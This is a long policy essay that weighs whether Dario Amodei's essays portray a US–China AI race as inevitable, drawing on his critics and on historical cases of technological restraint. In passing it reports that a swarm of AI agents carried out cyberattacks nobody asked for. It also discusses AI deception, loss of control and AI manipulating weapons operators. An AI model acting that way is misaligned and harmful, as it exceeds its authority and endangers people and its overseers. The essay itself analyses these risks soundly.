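# Do Dario Amodei's essays make an AI race look inevitable?

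## The essays and the accusation against them

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. Since October 2024 he has published seven essays on where AI is heading and what companies and governments should do about it. Most of them include an argument about a race between democracies and authoritarian states, especially China. Critics say Amodei helps bring this race about by telling readers that nobody can stop it, and thereby gives his own company a reason to compete.

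Amodei writes about the AI race as a competitor in it. According to the biography on his website, he has a doctorate in biophysics and worked on AI at Google Brain and then at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He and several colleagues left OpenAI to start Anthropic, which studies the dangers of AI and also sells it, very successfully. In January 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) counted Anthropic's models among the most advanced in the world. By September, Karpf (2026) judged in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race against OpenAI. Anthropic's shares now trade on the stock market.

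### The terms

The essays are about what Amodei calls powerful AI. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, he defined it as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, including biology, programming and writing. It can do anything a remote worker can do on a computer. It can work alone on jobs that take weeks, asking questions when it needs to. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Its owner can run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can work separately or together. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

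In 2024 Amodei thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026. In January 2026 he wrote that it might be only a year or two away, though it might also take considerably longer. He bases this on scaling laws, the observation that models get predictably better as developers train them with more computing power. He also expects recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems and so speed up progress.

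Alignment means getting an AI system to have the goals and behavior its makers intend, including when nobody can check. Developers cannot program this in directly. They set the conditions of training, and the model's inner workings emerge from it, which is why Amodei likes to repeat a colleague's remark that these systems are grown more than built. If alignment fails badly enough in a capable enough system, the result is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop or correct them. Amodei thinks this is a real risk, but he rejects the view that it is inevitable, or even probable on theoretical grounds alone.

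A race here means that rivals each develop AI faster than they would choose to if the others held back. Amodei's essays discuss two races, one between companies and one between states. He thinks laws and industry standards can manage the race between companies in democratic countries. For the race with China, he relies mainly on export controls, which are government limits on selling advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to other countries.

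### Seven essays in two years

Amodei wrote *Machines of Loving Grace* partly to correct the impression, which people had formed from Anthropic's work on risk, that he was a pessimist. He wanted to describe the future he thought the risks were putting in danger. Most of the essay is about curing disease, treating mental illness and ending poverty. Two short passages matter for the dispute. In the introduction, he explains that he usually talks about risks because the technology looked bound to arrive anyway, whereas human choices could change how dangerous it would be.

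In the other passage, from a section on peace and government, Amodei proposes what he calls an entente. A coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage in powerful AI by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly and keeping chips from adversaries. It would use the advantage to achieve military superiority, and would offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually be better off giving up the competition than continuing it. Amodei calls this his "current guess" at the best approach.

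Three months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which came close to leading American models on some tasks, and the stock of the American chip maker Nvidia fell about 17%. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei argued that the release did not weaken the case for keeping chips from China. He said DeepSeek's savings were roughly what the usual fall in costs would predict. He expected companies to spend such savings on training smarter models, so a country's access to chips would still decide whether it had powerful AI. He added in a footnote that the purpose of the export controls was to prevent military dominance, and that people in China should share in AI's medical and scientific benefits. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* summarized the essay less favorably, as a choice between living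 under all-powerful American-owned AI and living under all-powerful Chinese-owned AI.

The next essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), is mostly about science. Amodei argued for research into what happens inside AI models, so that developers could detect deception or a drive for power directly instead of inferring it from behavior. Anthropic's researchers had identified more than 30 million concepts inside one medium-sized model, and he suspected that even a small model held a billion or more. The company aimed to reliably detect most problems in its models by 2027, but he feared that powerful AI would arrive sooner. As part of this argument, he compared AI to a bus that people can steer but cannot stop, and suggested that export controls could give the research more time.

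Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 38-page essay on the dangers of AI, on 26 January 2026. He wrote that he wanted to "jolt people awake", and he went through five kinds of risk: AI systems acting on their own against people, individuals using AI for mass destruction, governments or other powerful actors using it to seize power, economic upheaval, and unforeseen side effects. The closing pages contain the fullest version of his argument about the race. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the essay good in many respects, though with major problems, and found it entirely consistent with what Amodei had said before.

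By June, Amodei wanted binding law. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model with serious implications for cybersecurity, had put the strategic importance of AI beyond doubt. He proposed that outside experts test the most capable models, much as regulators test aircraft, and that the government be able to block a release. The last part of the essay returns to the coalition of democracies, whose members would share chips with one another and deny them to adversaries. He hoped every country would eventually join. That month Anthropic also said the world should have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing the most advanced AI development, as Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety* reported.

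Two more essays followed in the autumn, and they complicate the accusation. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. His plan begins with outside evaluators working inside AI companies, moves on to coordination among companies in democracies, and ends with trying to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. He wrote that pacing does not mean halting. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that researchers could learn little from them about the dangers to come.

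The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), appeared on 30 November and set out principles for legislation and the steps Anthropic was taking voluntarily. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, lists two of these steps: a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help improve the next one, and a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model. Even so, Amodei calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in the essay.

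### The argument in five premises

Amodei has never set out his case as a numbered list. The closing pages of *The Adolescence of Technology* come closest, and with the other essays they support this reconstruction:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI. The basic recipe is simple and the rewards are enormous, so if one company declines, others will get there almost as fast.
2. If all the companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian states would keep going. Amodei sees no way to enforce an agreement that would make them stop.
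3. Being behind such a state would be disastrous. It could use powerful AI to overpower other countries and to repress its own people, perhaps permanently.
4. Democracies must therefore stay ahead.
5. Denying China chips and chipmaking machines gives democracies a lead, and they can spend part of that lead on building AI more carefully.

The first premise is about markets and engineering, and it would hold in a world without China. Alone, it implies that one company's restraint would achieve little, but governments could still restrain every company at once. The claim that authoritarian states would carry on regardless is meant to rule this out, so it is the premise that conflicts most directly with calls for an international pause.

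Even someone who grants both points might be willing to let China go first. A country that stayed out of the race would avoid the risk of building a dangerous system itself, and might be able to buy or copy the technology later. So the case for staying ahead also depends on the claim that coming second would be a disaster. In the June essay Amodei likened a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He also worries about repression, because today's autocrats need human soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse to carry out the worst orders, and AI would remove that need.

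The premise about chips addresses a difficulty that Amodei admits. Building AI carefully takes time, which is hard to spare while trying to stay ahead. In January Amodei called this a "genuine tension". His solution is export controls, because they slow the other side down. If the controls work, democracies can be somewhat cautious and still win.

Set out like this, the argument looks more rigid than it does in the essays. In the January essay, Amodei said he was not claiming that any of the dangers he described were certain, or even likely. He also worries about the side he wants to win. His list of actors who might use AI to seize power begins with the Chinese Communist Party, followed by democratic governments, and also includes AI companies. In September he changed his view of how fast the leading companies should go and called for a slower pace, but he still wants to keep the American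 lead.

### The accusation

On this account, these premises come true partly because powerful people believe them. If the head of every leading AI company accepts the premises, each concludes that stopping would change only who wins, so each carries on. Each can then point to the others as proof that nobody was ever going to stop. Something similar can happen between governments. If American policy is to stay ahead and keep chips from China, Chinese officials have good reason to hurry, and Americans will read their hurry as confirmation that China would never have agreed to slow down.

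Critics can also object on moral grounds that the argument turns joining a dangerous race into a duty, and that any competitor can use it. An OpenAI executive could justify building quickly by saying that Anthropic will not stop, and the head of a Chinese laboratory could say the same of the United States. Because the reasoning justifies every competitor, critics can say it is an excuse, especially convenient for someone whose company is ahead, and does not help decide whether anyone should be racing.

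Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns against the development of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), writes that one camp in AI safety typically makes this excuse, arguing that superintelligence is inevitable for some reason and that their own group had therefore better be the one to build it. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, he also calls Amodei's entente strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to America's own security interests.

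Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, disputes the opening premise. "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable," he writes. Regulation shapes what companies find profitable, and in his view today's race results from a handful of companies competing for customers and investors with little to restrain them. His objection to the industry policing itself does not depend on Amodei being insincere.

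Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the course of AI, thinks the weak point is the assumption about China. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. On this view, what China would do depends on what the United States does first. But Lifland shares more of Amodei's worry than the other critics do. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless, he would want the United States to resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

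The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the danger is so great that going somewhat slower would matter little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he dismissed the 14-day wait as far too small to make a difference. He had earlier compared the race to driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, where the only sensible thing to do is stop the car.

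Amodei accepts that believing something will happen can help make it happen. In the January essay he calls the belief that AI will inevitably bring doom "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". His critics say much the same about the belief that an AI race is inevitable.

### Amodei's account of his aim

Amodei describes Anthropic as an attempt at a middle way. In September he wrote that refusing to build AI would either deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic was meant to show that a company could build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that rivals would have to compete with it on safety, which he calls a "race to the top". On this account, commercial success is part of the plan, because rivals have little reason to copy a cautious company that fails.

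He also sees himself as giving warnings that do him some harm. He says that Anthropic's talk of danger has brought accusations of hype, doom-mongering and trying to get regulation written in its own favor, and that people have told him its public stands on policy could lead the government to treat it unfavorably. In the November essay, Amodei writes that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI, so they have to consider how to build it as well as whether to. He objects to comparing AI development to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He also says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

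## What the essays say cannot be avoided

Amodei holds that people can decide how to build AI, but not whether anyone builds it. The word "inevitable" blurs that distinction because it can mean at least four things: that somebody will build powerful AI eventually, that somebody will build it soon, that companies and governments will race each other to it, or that no choice people make now will change how things turn out. Someone can accept some of these claims and reject the rest. Humanity might be bound to build powerful AI someday and still have fifty years to prepare, and it might get there without a race.

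### Which of the four claims Amodei makes

Amodei is close to certain that powerful AI will eventually arrive. In the closing pages of the January 2026 essay, he writes that its creation was "probably inevitable" once humans invented the transistor, or arguably once they learned to control fire. He argues that the formula is very simple, and that such systems almost emerge by themselves from the right data and enough computing power. He is less guarded in the April 2025 essay, where he calls the technology's progress "inexorable" and describes this as perhaps the most important lesson of his ten years in the field.

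Amodei is more careful about dates. In January he saw a decent chance of powerful AI within one to two years and a very strong chance within the next few. He wrote that if the exponential trend continues, AI must overtake people at almost everything within a few years, but that the trend might not continue and AI might advance far more slowly than he imagines. His company, Anthropic, had already gone further in its statement on the Paris AI summit of February 2025, which said the "country of geniuses" would almost certainly exist by 2030.

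It is less clear whether Amodei thinks the race can be avoided. He writes that authoritarian countries would keep going even if every company in the democracies stopped. On persuading those countries to stop, he writes "I don't see how", which leaves open the possibility that somebody else could find a way. Earlier, in April 2025, he had argued that if the United States and China reached powerful AI together, which he expected to happen without export controls, the pressure on both would rule out practically any slowdown. He thought some slowing was possible if the United States had a clear lead. By September 2026 he was proposing that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while warning that some parts of his plan might prove much harder than others. So he treats the race as what present incentives will produce unless somebody changes them, and he thinks law can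 change them for the companies.

Amodei denies that the outcome is fixed. In the April essay, he writes that people can still choose the order in which they build things, how they use AI and how they introduce it to society. In June he wanted the authorities to be able to block or reverse the release of an unsafe model, which suggests he thinks intervention can make a difference. He thinks humanity's odds are good if it acts decisively and carefully.

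Some of the dispute comes from readers conflating these claims. Amodei wrote in the January essay that the prize is so large that civilization finds it very difficult to impose any restraint. Quartz took him to be making a stronger claim, that nobody inside the race can be trusted to slow it down. Karpf objects that regulation shapes how a technology develops. Amodei would agree that it shapes how the technology is used, but the two differ over whether regulation could keep powerful AI from arriving at all.

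### From a simple recipe to an unstoppable technology

In the January essay, Amodei offers the remark about transistors and fire in support of the claim that stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, is "fundamentally untenable", but the remark doesn't support that claim very well.

One problem is that this claim leaves the timing open. Humans have controlled fire for hundreds of thousands of years, and engineers at Bell Labs built the first transistor in 1947. If powerful AI was inevitable from either moment, it could still take a very long time to arrive, and it could take another ten or thirty years from now. Governments today are deciding about AI on a timescale of years, so knowing that the technology was always going to come at some point is almost no help to them. Amodei may have intended only a flourish, as the "arguably" suggests, but then the argument needs another basis.

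Even if powerful AI is certain to arrive, a rough calculation shows that governments could delay it by years. Suppose developers reach it once they have enough effective computing power, meaning raw computing power multiplied by the efficiency of their methods. If raw power grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, effective computing power grows twelvefold. If powerful AI is five years away at that rate, it requires 12⁵, or about 250,000, times today's effective computing power. If governments froze raw power today, efficiency alone would take a little over eleven years to make up that factor. If efficiency instead grew sixfold a year throughout, the freeze would lengthen a five-year wait to about nine years. These numbers are only illustrative. AI that speeds up research would shorten the delay, and a shortage of chips for experiments would lengthen it.

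The other problem is that a simple formula can require inputs that are hard to get. Amodei's China policy depends on this. In the same January essay, he calls chips and the tools for making them the single greatest bottleneck to powerful AI. He writes that China is several years behind the United States in producing advanced chips in quantity, and that withholding them could delay authoritarian countries for a few years but no longer. He therefore believes that governments can considerably slow this technology in a huge country with every reason to want it, by denying it one input. The simplicity of the formula therefore cannot be what makes a general slowdown untenable.

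Amodei could reasonably answer that keeping chips from a rival hurts the rival most, whereas limiting one's own chips means trusting the rival to do the same, and he sees no way to enforce such a deal. He may well be right, but this is an argument about governments, and it would be just as strong if AI were extremely complicated. People might also be able to develop a way to enforce a deal. In July 2026, employees of AI companies signed a letter asking for tools to verify and coordinate a slowdown, and for other countries to be involved in building them (Fortune, 2026).

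Amodei has since changed his position on slowing down. In January he called stopping "or even substantially slowing" untenable, but in September he called for a slower pace, writing that even an extra year or two before the critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. Measured against the shortest timeline he gave in January, that would roughly double the time remaining, which is a substantial slowdown. In the corresponding sentence of the November essay, he rules out only stopping and pausing.

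### When restraint has worked

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts used historical examples to argue against this sort of fatalism in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022). She thought people worried about AI had dismissed slowing it far too quickly, as if nobody had ever held back a valuable technology. Her counterexamples include nuclear power, human cloning, geoengineering and a good deal of medical research. American regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s into the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about half a million people a year. Few of her examples needed a world government. Grace also questioned how strong the incentive to build dangerous AI is. People have little reason to want a machine that is likely to kill them, so the incentive depends a lot on whether they believe in the danger.

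Her list shows that restraint is common. Whether it could work for AI depends on what made it work elsewhere, so four cases deserve a closer look.

In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain recombinant DNA experiments, which combine genes from different organisms, because they feared creating new pathogens. Scientists appear to have complied. In February 1975 they met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety rules that required stricter containment for riskier experiments. The American government turned these rules into guidelines for research it funded, then relaxed them as the feared hazards failed to appear.

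The pause was short, the field was small, and much of the work depended on public money, so funders could enforce the rules that followed. The biologists also knew what they wanted the time for, which is the closest parallel to AI. Amodei saw no good use for extra time in 2023, but he thinks today's models have given researchers one. In most other ways, the comparison makes an AI pause look easier than it would be. The biologists had no investors waiting for a return, and their pause wasn't going to give a rival army an advantage.

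**Editing human embryos.** In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos, making changes they could pass on to their children. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. The recipe is simple, since the editing tool, CRISPR, is cheap and many laboratories can use it. Yet the announcement did not lead many others to try it. Dozens of countries prohibit the practice, a doctor who tried it would risk their career, and most prospective parents can avoid passing on a serious genetic disease by screening embryos instead.

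The case of gene-edited babies counts against the argument that a technology can't be stopped if its method is easy. But one determined man still broke the norm against it. If a single violation could be catastrophic, as Amodei fears with powerful AI, a norm that nearly everybody observes might not be enough. The demand for edited babies has also never come close to the demand for AI.

The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, largely because they added little to its nuclear arsenal and poorer countries could easily copy them. An international treaty banned them in 1972 but had no system of inspection. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built an enormous weapons program, which Russia's president acknowledged only in 1992.

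The history of the biological weapons treaties illustrates Amodei's worry about authoritarian states very well, but he still cites the treaties as a hopeful precedent. He describes himself as generally a skeptic about international cooperation on AI, but thinks countries might agree to stop AI from helping terrorists make biological weapons, since dictators don't want massive bioterrorist attacks either. No dictator wants to lose control of AI, but the same reasoning doesn't extend to that risk, probably because slowing its AI might reduce a government's military power, whereas it gives up nothing it values by keeping plague recipes away from terrorists.

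**Nuclear weapons.** In the 1960s the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design an atomic bomb from public information. They produced a workable design in about three years, so knowing how to design a bomb was not the obstacle even then. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb within a decade or so, but nine have it today. Making highly enriched uranium or plutonium takes large plants that are hard to hide, inspectors monitor the materials, and many countries that could have built a bomb chose to rely on an ally's.

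This is the most useful of the four as a model for AI, because advanced chips also come from a handful of factories. But the number of chips needed for a given level of AI shrinks every year, unlike the amount of uranium in a bomb. Restraint also came too late to prevent an arms race in which the countries that already had the weapons built tens of thousands of them.

So the general rule behind Amodei's January passage, that nobody can hold back a simple and valuable technology, is false. But his narrower worry about AI still stands, because none of these technologies offered both huge profits and a decisive military advantage, and AI may.

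Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, made a version of this argument in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000). He proposed that humanity give up the most dangerous lines of research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which he called "relinquishment", and cited America's renunciation of biological weapons as a precedent. In a footnote to the January essay, Amodei says that Joy's article had a profound effect on him when it came out and that its warnings were surprisingly prescient. He rejects the proposal in half a sentence, writing that Joy was too pessimistic and that giving up whole areas of technology is not the answer.

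The footnote doesn't address whether relinquishment would be possible. The September essay gives a better reason for thinking it would be wrong. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and that he himself survived a cancer nobody could have treated fifty years ago. If AI brings cures sooner, delaying it would let people die who could have been saved, as the ban on strep A trials may have done. This is a serious argument against giving up AI for good, but a weaker one against a delay of a few years, and Amodei now accepts some delay himself.

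### The charge of a double standard

Amodei is a demanding critic of the belief that AI will inevitably destroy humanity. He says people who hold it mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof. He warns that clean-sounding stories about AI often turn out wrong, and that this one rests on many hidden assumptions. He also calls the belief self-fulfilling.

A critic can apply each of these complaints about the pessimists to Amodei's own passage about stopping. It too is a conceptual argument about incentives, in which companies will build AI because it is worth trillions and states will not give it up because it brings power. It also assumes, for example, that Chinese leaders see the dangers and rewards as Amodei does, and that no accident will frighten governments into changing their minds. And a belief that nobody can slow AI might discourage people from trying.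 Amodei never tests his own claim against these complaints. Mowshowitz makes a related complaint, that the passage on "doomerism" narrows the options readers are invited to consider.

The best reply is that predictions about the motives of a machine much more intelligent than people rest heavily on theory, because nobody has observed one, while the pursuit of profit by companies and of military advantage by governments is well documented. When Amodei wrote in January, American policymakers had also largely rejected even the modest measures Anthropic favored, and a government unwilling to restrict chip sales to a rival seemed unlikely to restrict its own industry.

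Amodei could add that believing AI is inevitable affects people differently from believing it will kill everyone. Someone sure that AI will kill everyone may see no point in working on safety, but someone who thinks AI is coming regardless, and that its dangers depend on how people build it, has good reason to. Amodei always pairs the claim that AI cannot be stopped with the claim that it can be steered.

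This shows that Amodei was not fatalistic about the outcome, but it does less to justify his confidence that a slowdown was out of the question. That political forecast also had hidden assumptions, and it did not hold up through the year. Karpf notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, both competitors, responded favorably to the September plan. Their praise doesn't commit either man to slowing down, but the January essay would not have led a reader to expect even praise. Amodei had good evidence that slowing AI would be hard, but he wrote as though it showed more than that.

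### Inevitability and power

James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, is more interested in what people gain by making such forecasts than in whether the forecasts are accurate. In a December 2025 essay for the magazine *Noema*, he treats the claim that superintelligence is inevitable as a claim to power. If the public accepts that it is coming, people stop asking whether to build it, and its builders become the natural authorities on how everyone else should prepare. Political choices about who owns AI and who benefits from it start to look like technical problems for experts.

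O'Sullivan's argument is persuasive about how the idea can work, and it fits Amodei's position uncomfortably well, because he forecasts the technology, sells it and advises governments about it. But a claim can be true even when it is useful to the person making it, so we still need to check the forecast, and O'Sullivan's argument is a reason to do so more carefully. Amodei also does some things that someone trying to hoard authority would avoid. In January, for example, he wrote that the governance of AI companies deserves a lot of scrutiny.

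In *Which Side of the AI Safety Community Are You In?* (2025), Tegmark used the same question to divide people who worry about AI into two camps. The first takes superintelligence as given because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, and he accuses it of using inevitability as an excuse. The second thinks nobody should race to build superintelligence, since it could escape human control, entrench tyranny or kill everyone. Tegmark used two public statements to tell the camps apart. In 2023, Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence warning that AI might cause human extinction. None of the heads of the leading American AI companies signed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely.

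Tegmark divides people by whether they think superintelligence is coming. Amodei's January essay puts him among those who think it is, though he writes about powerful AI, which need not be as capable as what Tegmark means by superintelligence. He has been harder to classify since September, because he now wants to slow down something he still expects to arrive. Lifland is also hard to classify, since his call for a pause allows for resuming if talks with China fail. Tegmark's division doesn't capture much of the disagreement between Lifland and Amodei, which is over how hard to try to delay superintelligence before concluding that nobody can.

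## The case for staying ahead of China

Amodei thinks it matters enormously which country builds powerful AI first, which is a separate claim from saying that somebody is bound to build it. He made his most detailed case in January 2025, in the essay on DeepSeek and export controls. A few weeks earlier, he had written an op-ed with Matt Pottinger, a former White House official, in favor of limiting chip sales to China. Then DeepSeek released models that were good and cheap, and Amodei argued that this made the limits more important.

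### Falling costs, growing budgets

Amodei starts from the scaling laws. In his hypothetical example, a model that costs $1 million to train can do 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model can do 40%, and a $100 million model can do 60%. Researchers also keep finding ways to train models more efficiently, and an idea that doubles efficiency cuts the cost of the 40% model to $5 million. In 2020 his team estimated that better algorithms improved efficiency by a factor of about 1.68 a year, and by 2025 he guessed that the overall improvement was about fourfold a year.

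Companies spend the savings on smarter models rather than buying fewer chips, and then raise their budgets, because a smarter model is worth much more to them than a cheaper one.

In his view, DeepSeek fits this pattern. The company reported spending about $6 million to train V3, the model underneath R1. The billions that people compared this with cover everything American companies do, while training Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote, and ordinary progress over that time would make an equally good model three or four times cheaper to train. Amodei also judged V3 to be worse by roughly a factor of two, so a training cost eight times lower than Sonnet's would have been unremarkable.

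R1 added a second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for reaching correct answers. Companies had spent so little on this stage that going from $100,000 to $1 million still produced huge gains, so several of them could briefly make good reasoning models at low cost. Amodei expected that to end as budgets grew. DeepSeek also had substantial resources. It reportedly had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion, and Amodei guessed that the major American companies had only two or three times as many.

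### One superpower or two

Amodei therefore forecast that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Several American companies would certainly have the chips. China would have to buy or smuggle American ones, because its own would not be competitive any time soon. He thought smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion. He concluded that well-enforced export controls were "the only thing that can prevent China from getting millions of chips".

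If China got the chips, the world would be bipolar, with powerful AI in both the United States and China. Amodei did not expect a stable balance. He thought China could devote more talent, money and attention to military uses, even if the two countries' AI were equally good. Combined with its enormous industrial base, this might give China a commanding lead in everything.

Amodei argued that if China did not get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have powerful AI, and the world would be unipolar for at least a while. He wrote that it was unclear whether this would last, but a temporary lead might become a lasting one because AI systems can eventually help make smarter AI systems.

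A lot depends on that last step, as his own figures show. Suppose the first powerful AI costs $40 billion to build in 2027, and the cost of matching it falls fourfold a year. Matching it would then cost $10 billion in 2028, $2.5 billion in 2029 and about $600 million in 2030, which is less than the $1 billion he thought smugglers could hide. The leader would have something better by then, and China would still need many more chips to run millions of copies. But the controls could no longer stop China from building what the United States had built three years earlier. On these numbers, the controls would delay China by a few years, and only AI's contribution to its own improvement could make the American lead permanent. By September 2026 Amodei thought AI had begun to speed up its own development, which makes a permanent lead more plausible, although China's AI would presumably speed up China's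 research too.

In the footnote about military dominance, Amodei limited the purpose of staying ahead by writing that everyone should benefit from AI. But a data center that can plan a war can also search for cancer drugs, so keeping chips out of China denies it both the military capability and the drugs, unless it can get the drugs from abroad. In January 2026, as the American government moved to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, Amodei compared such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea in a Davos interview, Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). Nuclear weapons can't be used to find cures, so the comparison leaves out the benefits he mentioned in the footnote.

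Amodei has also stated aims that go considerably beyond stopping China from becoming dominant. In the January 2026 essay, he wrote that a dominant coalition of democracies could contain autocracies and limit their abuses of AI, and he supported using AI to help intelligence services "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". An official in Beijing would probably pay more attention to these aims than to the footnote.

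### The argument the essay left out

In his essay on export controls, Amodei explains why democracies need better models than China and how chips could secure that advantage. He does not mention using any of the lead to work on safety. Someone who read only that essay could reasonably conclude that he wanted the lead for its own sake.

Amodei made the safety argument days later, in an interview published in *ChinaTalk* on 5 February (Schneider, 2025). Schneider asked him how somebody who had warned about races for years had come to support export controls. *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025), an essay in the Cairo Review by the technology analyst Paul Triolo, quotes Amodei saying in 2017 that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen".

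Amodei said on ChinaTalk that he wanted the United States to have a lead over China partly because he was still worried about a race. He argued that if the two countries were level at every stage, it would be rational for both to keep pushing, and each would have to fear the other's power and mistakes. He accepted the usual argument against regulating American AI, that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down. He saw export controls as a way to avoid this problem, because if the United States were two years ahead, it might spend six months of that lead making its systems safe and still be first.

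Amodei thought the United States could stay ahead by speeding up or by holding China back. He preferred to rely on export controls because speeding up leaves less time to be careful, though he thought some acceleration would be necessary too. He called the plan his guess and said it might be futile. He said he had long thought the United States should stay ahead but had only just started talking about it. By April he had brought the idea of gaining time into his essays, in the one on interpretability.

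The military and safety reasons for wanting a lead conflict, because a country seeking military advantage should keep every month of its lead, while a month helps safety only if the country is willing to give it up. The conflict would be sharpest once AI did most of the work of improving AI. Amodei thinks a temporary lead could become lasting at that point, so a six-month pause would set the leader back most then. But developers would also have their strongest reason to stop and check what their systems were doing. He admitted to Schneider that there were real trade-offs, but he did not say which purpose should take priority at that point.

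### From the entente to the coalition

The export-controls essay added detail to part of a strategy that Amodei had sketched in October 2024. He called the strategy "entente", a word he took from the title of a forthcoming paper by RAND, an American research organization, which he said laid out roughly the same plan. He wanted the democracies to gain an advantage, "even just a temporary one", partly by "scaling quickly", and hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

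Tegmark's *The Hopium Wars: The AGI Entente Delusion* (2024) calls Amodei's phrase "scaling quickly" "nerd-code" for racing to build AGI. By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, Tegmark means AI that can do essentially every mental task at least as well as a person, which is close to what Amodei calls powerful AI. Tegmark's reading is fair. A coalition that scales quickly to get ahead of a rival is racing, and Amodei didn't say in the passage how fast would be too fast.

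By 2026 the language had changed. In May, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) described two possible futures, one in which the United States leads China by 12 to 24 months and another in which they are neck and neck. The company warned that calling the competition a race could falsely suggest a finish line, after which one side has won for good. This fits poorly with the hope that a temporary lead might become permanent. Without a finish line, the leader has to keep its lead indefinitely and can never be sure that it is safe to give any of it up. Anthropic answers that a lead grows by itself, since more computing power allows more experiments, which produce better methods.

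Under the June essay's plan for a coalition, members would share chips, align their safety rules, spread AI's benefits, defend one another, reject the use of AI for repression, and cooperate on job losses. The plan does not use the phrase "scaling quickly". Amodei lists two bills in Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH, as a good first step toward tighter controls.

The June essay doesn't propose an agreement with China on how fast to develop AI. Its section on safety covers coordination among members, and China could become one only by giving up the kind of surveillance state it now runs. The stated aim for regimes that refuse is to "contain and outcompete" them. Anthropic's May paper supports safety talks with Chinese experts and argues that they would go best if America had a large lead, but it doesn't propose a limit on pace either. Amodei had told Schneider that cooperation was worth trying,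 though he was skeptical. In September, he published his first plan that included trying to reach agreement with authoritarian governments, as its last stage.

### Whether AI could be decisive

The case depends on powerful AI giving a country far more than the usual benefits of better technology. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme version a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. Mateusz, a researcher who examined the idea for the group Convergence Analysis in 2025, noticed that advocates of racing tend to treat four separate claims as one. They assume that such an advantage is possible, that the United States would benefit from having it first, that it could get it soon enough to justify the effort, and that trying would still be the best plan once other countries reacted.

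Mateusz equates Amodei's "robust military superiority" with Bostrom's term. That overstates what Amodei wrote about the democracies, since a country can have military superiority without being able to rule the world. But Bostrom's term is close to what Amodei fears from China. In the January 2026 essay, he compared a war between a country with powerful AI and one without it to a war between humans and mice, and he raised the possibility of a global totalitarian dictatorship.

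Amodei takes seriously the objection that China and the United States can deter each other with nuclear weapons. He suggests that powerful AI might find nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that give warning of a launch. It might also use surveillance and propaganda to take over a country so gradually that there was never a clear moment to retaliate. And a government might not be willing to use nuclear weapons against a swarm of drones, even one about to conquer it. He concedes that none of this may be feasible, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on that.

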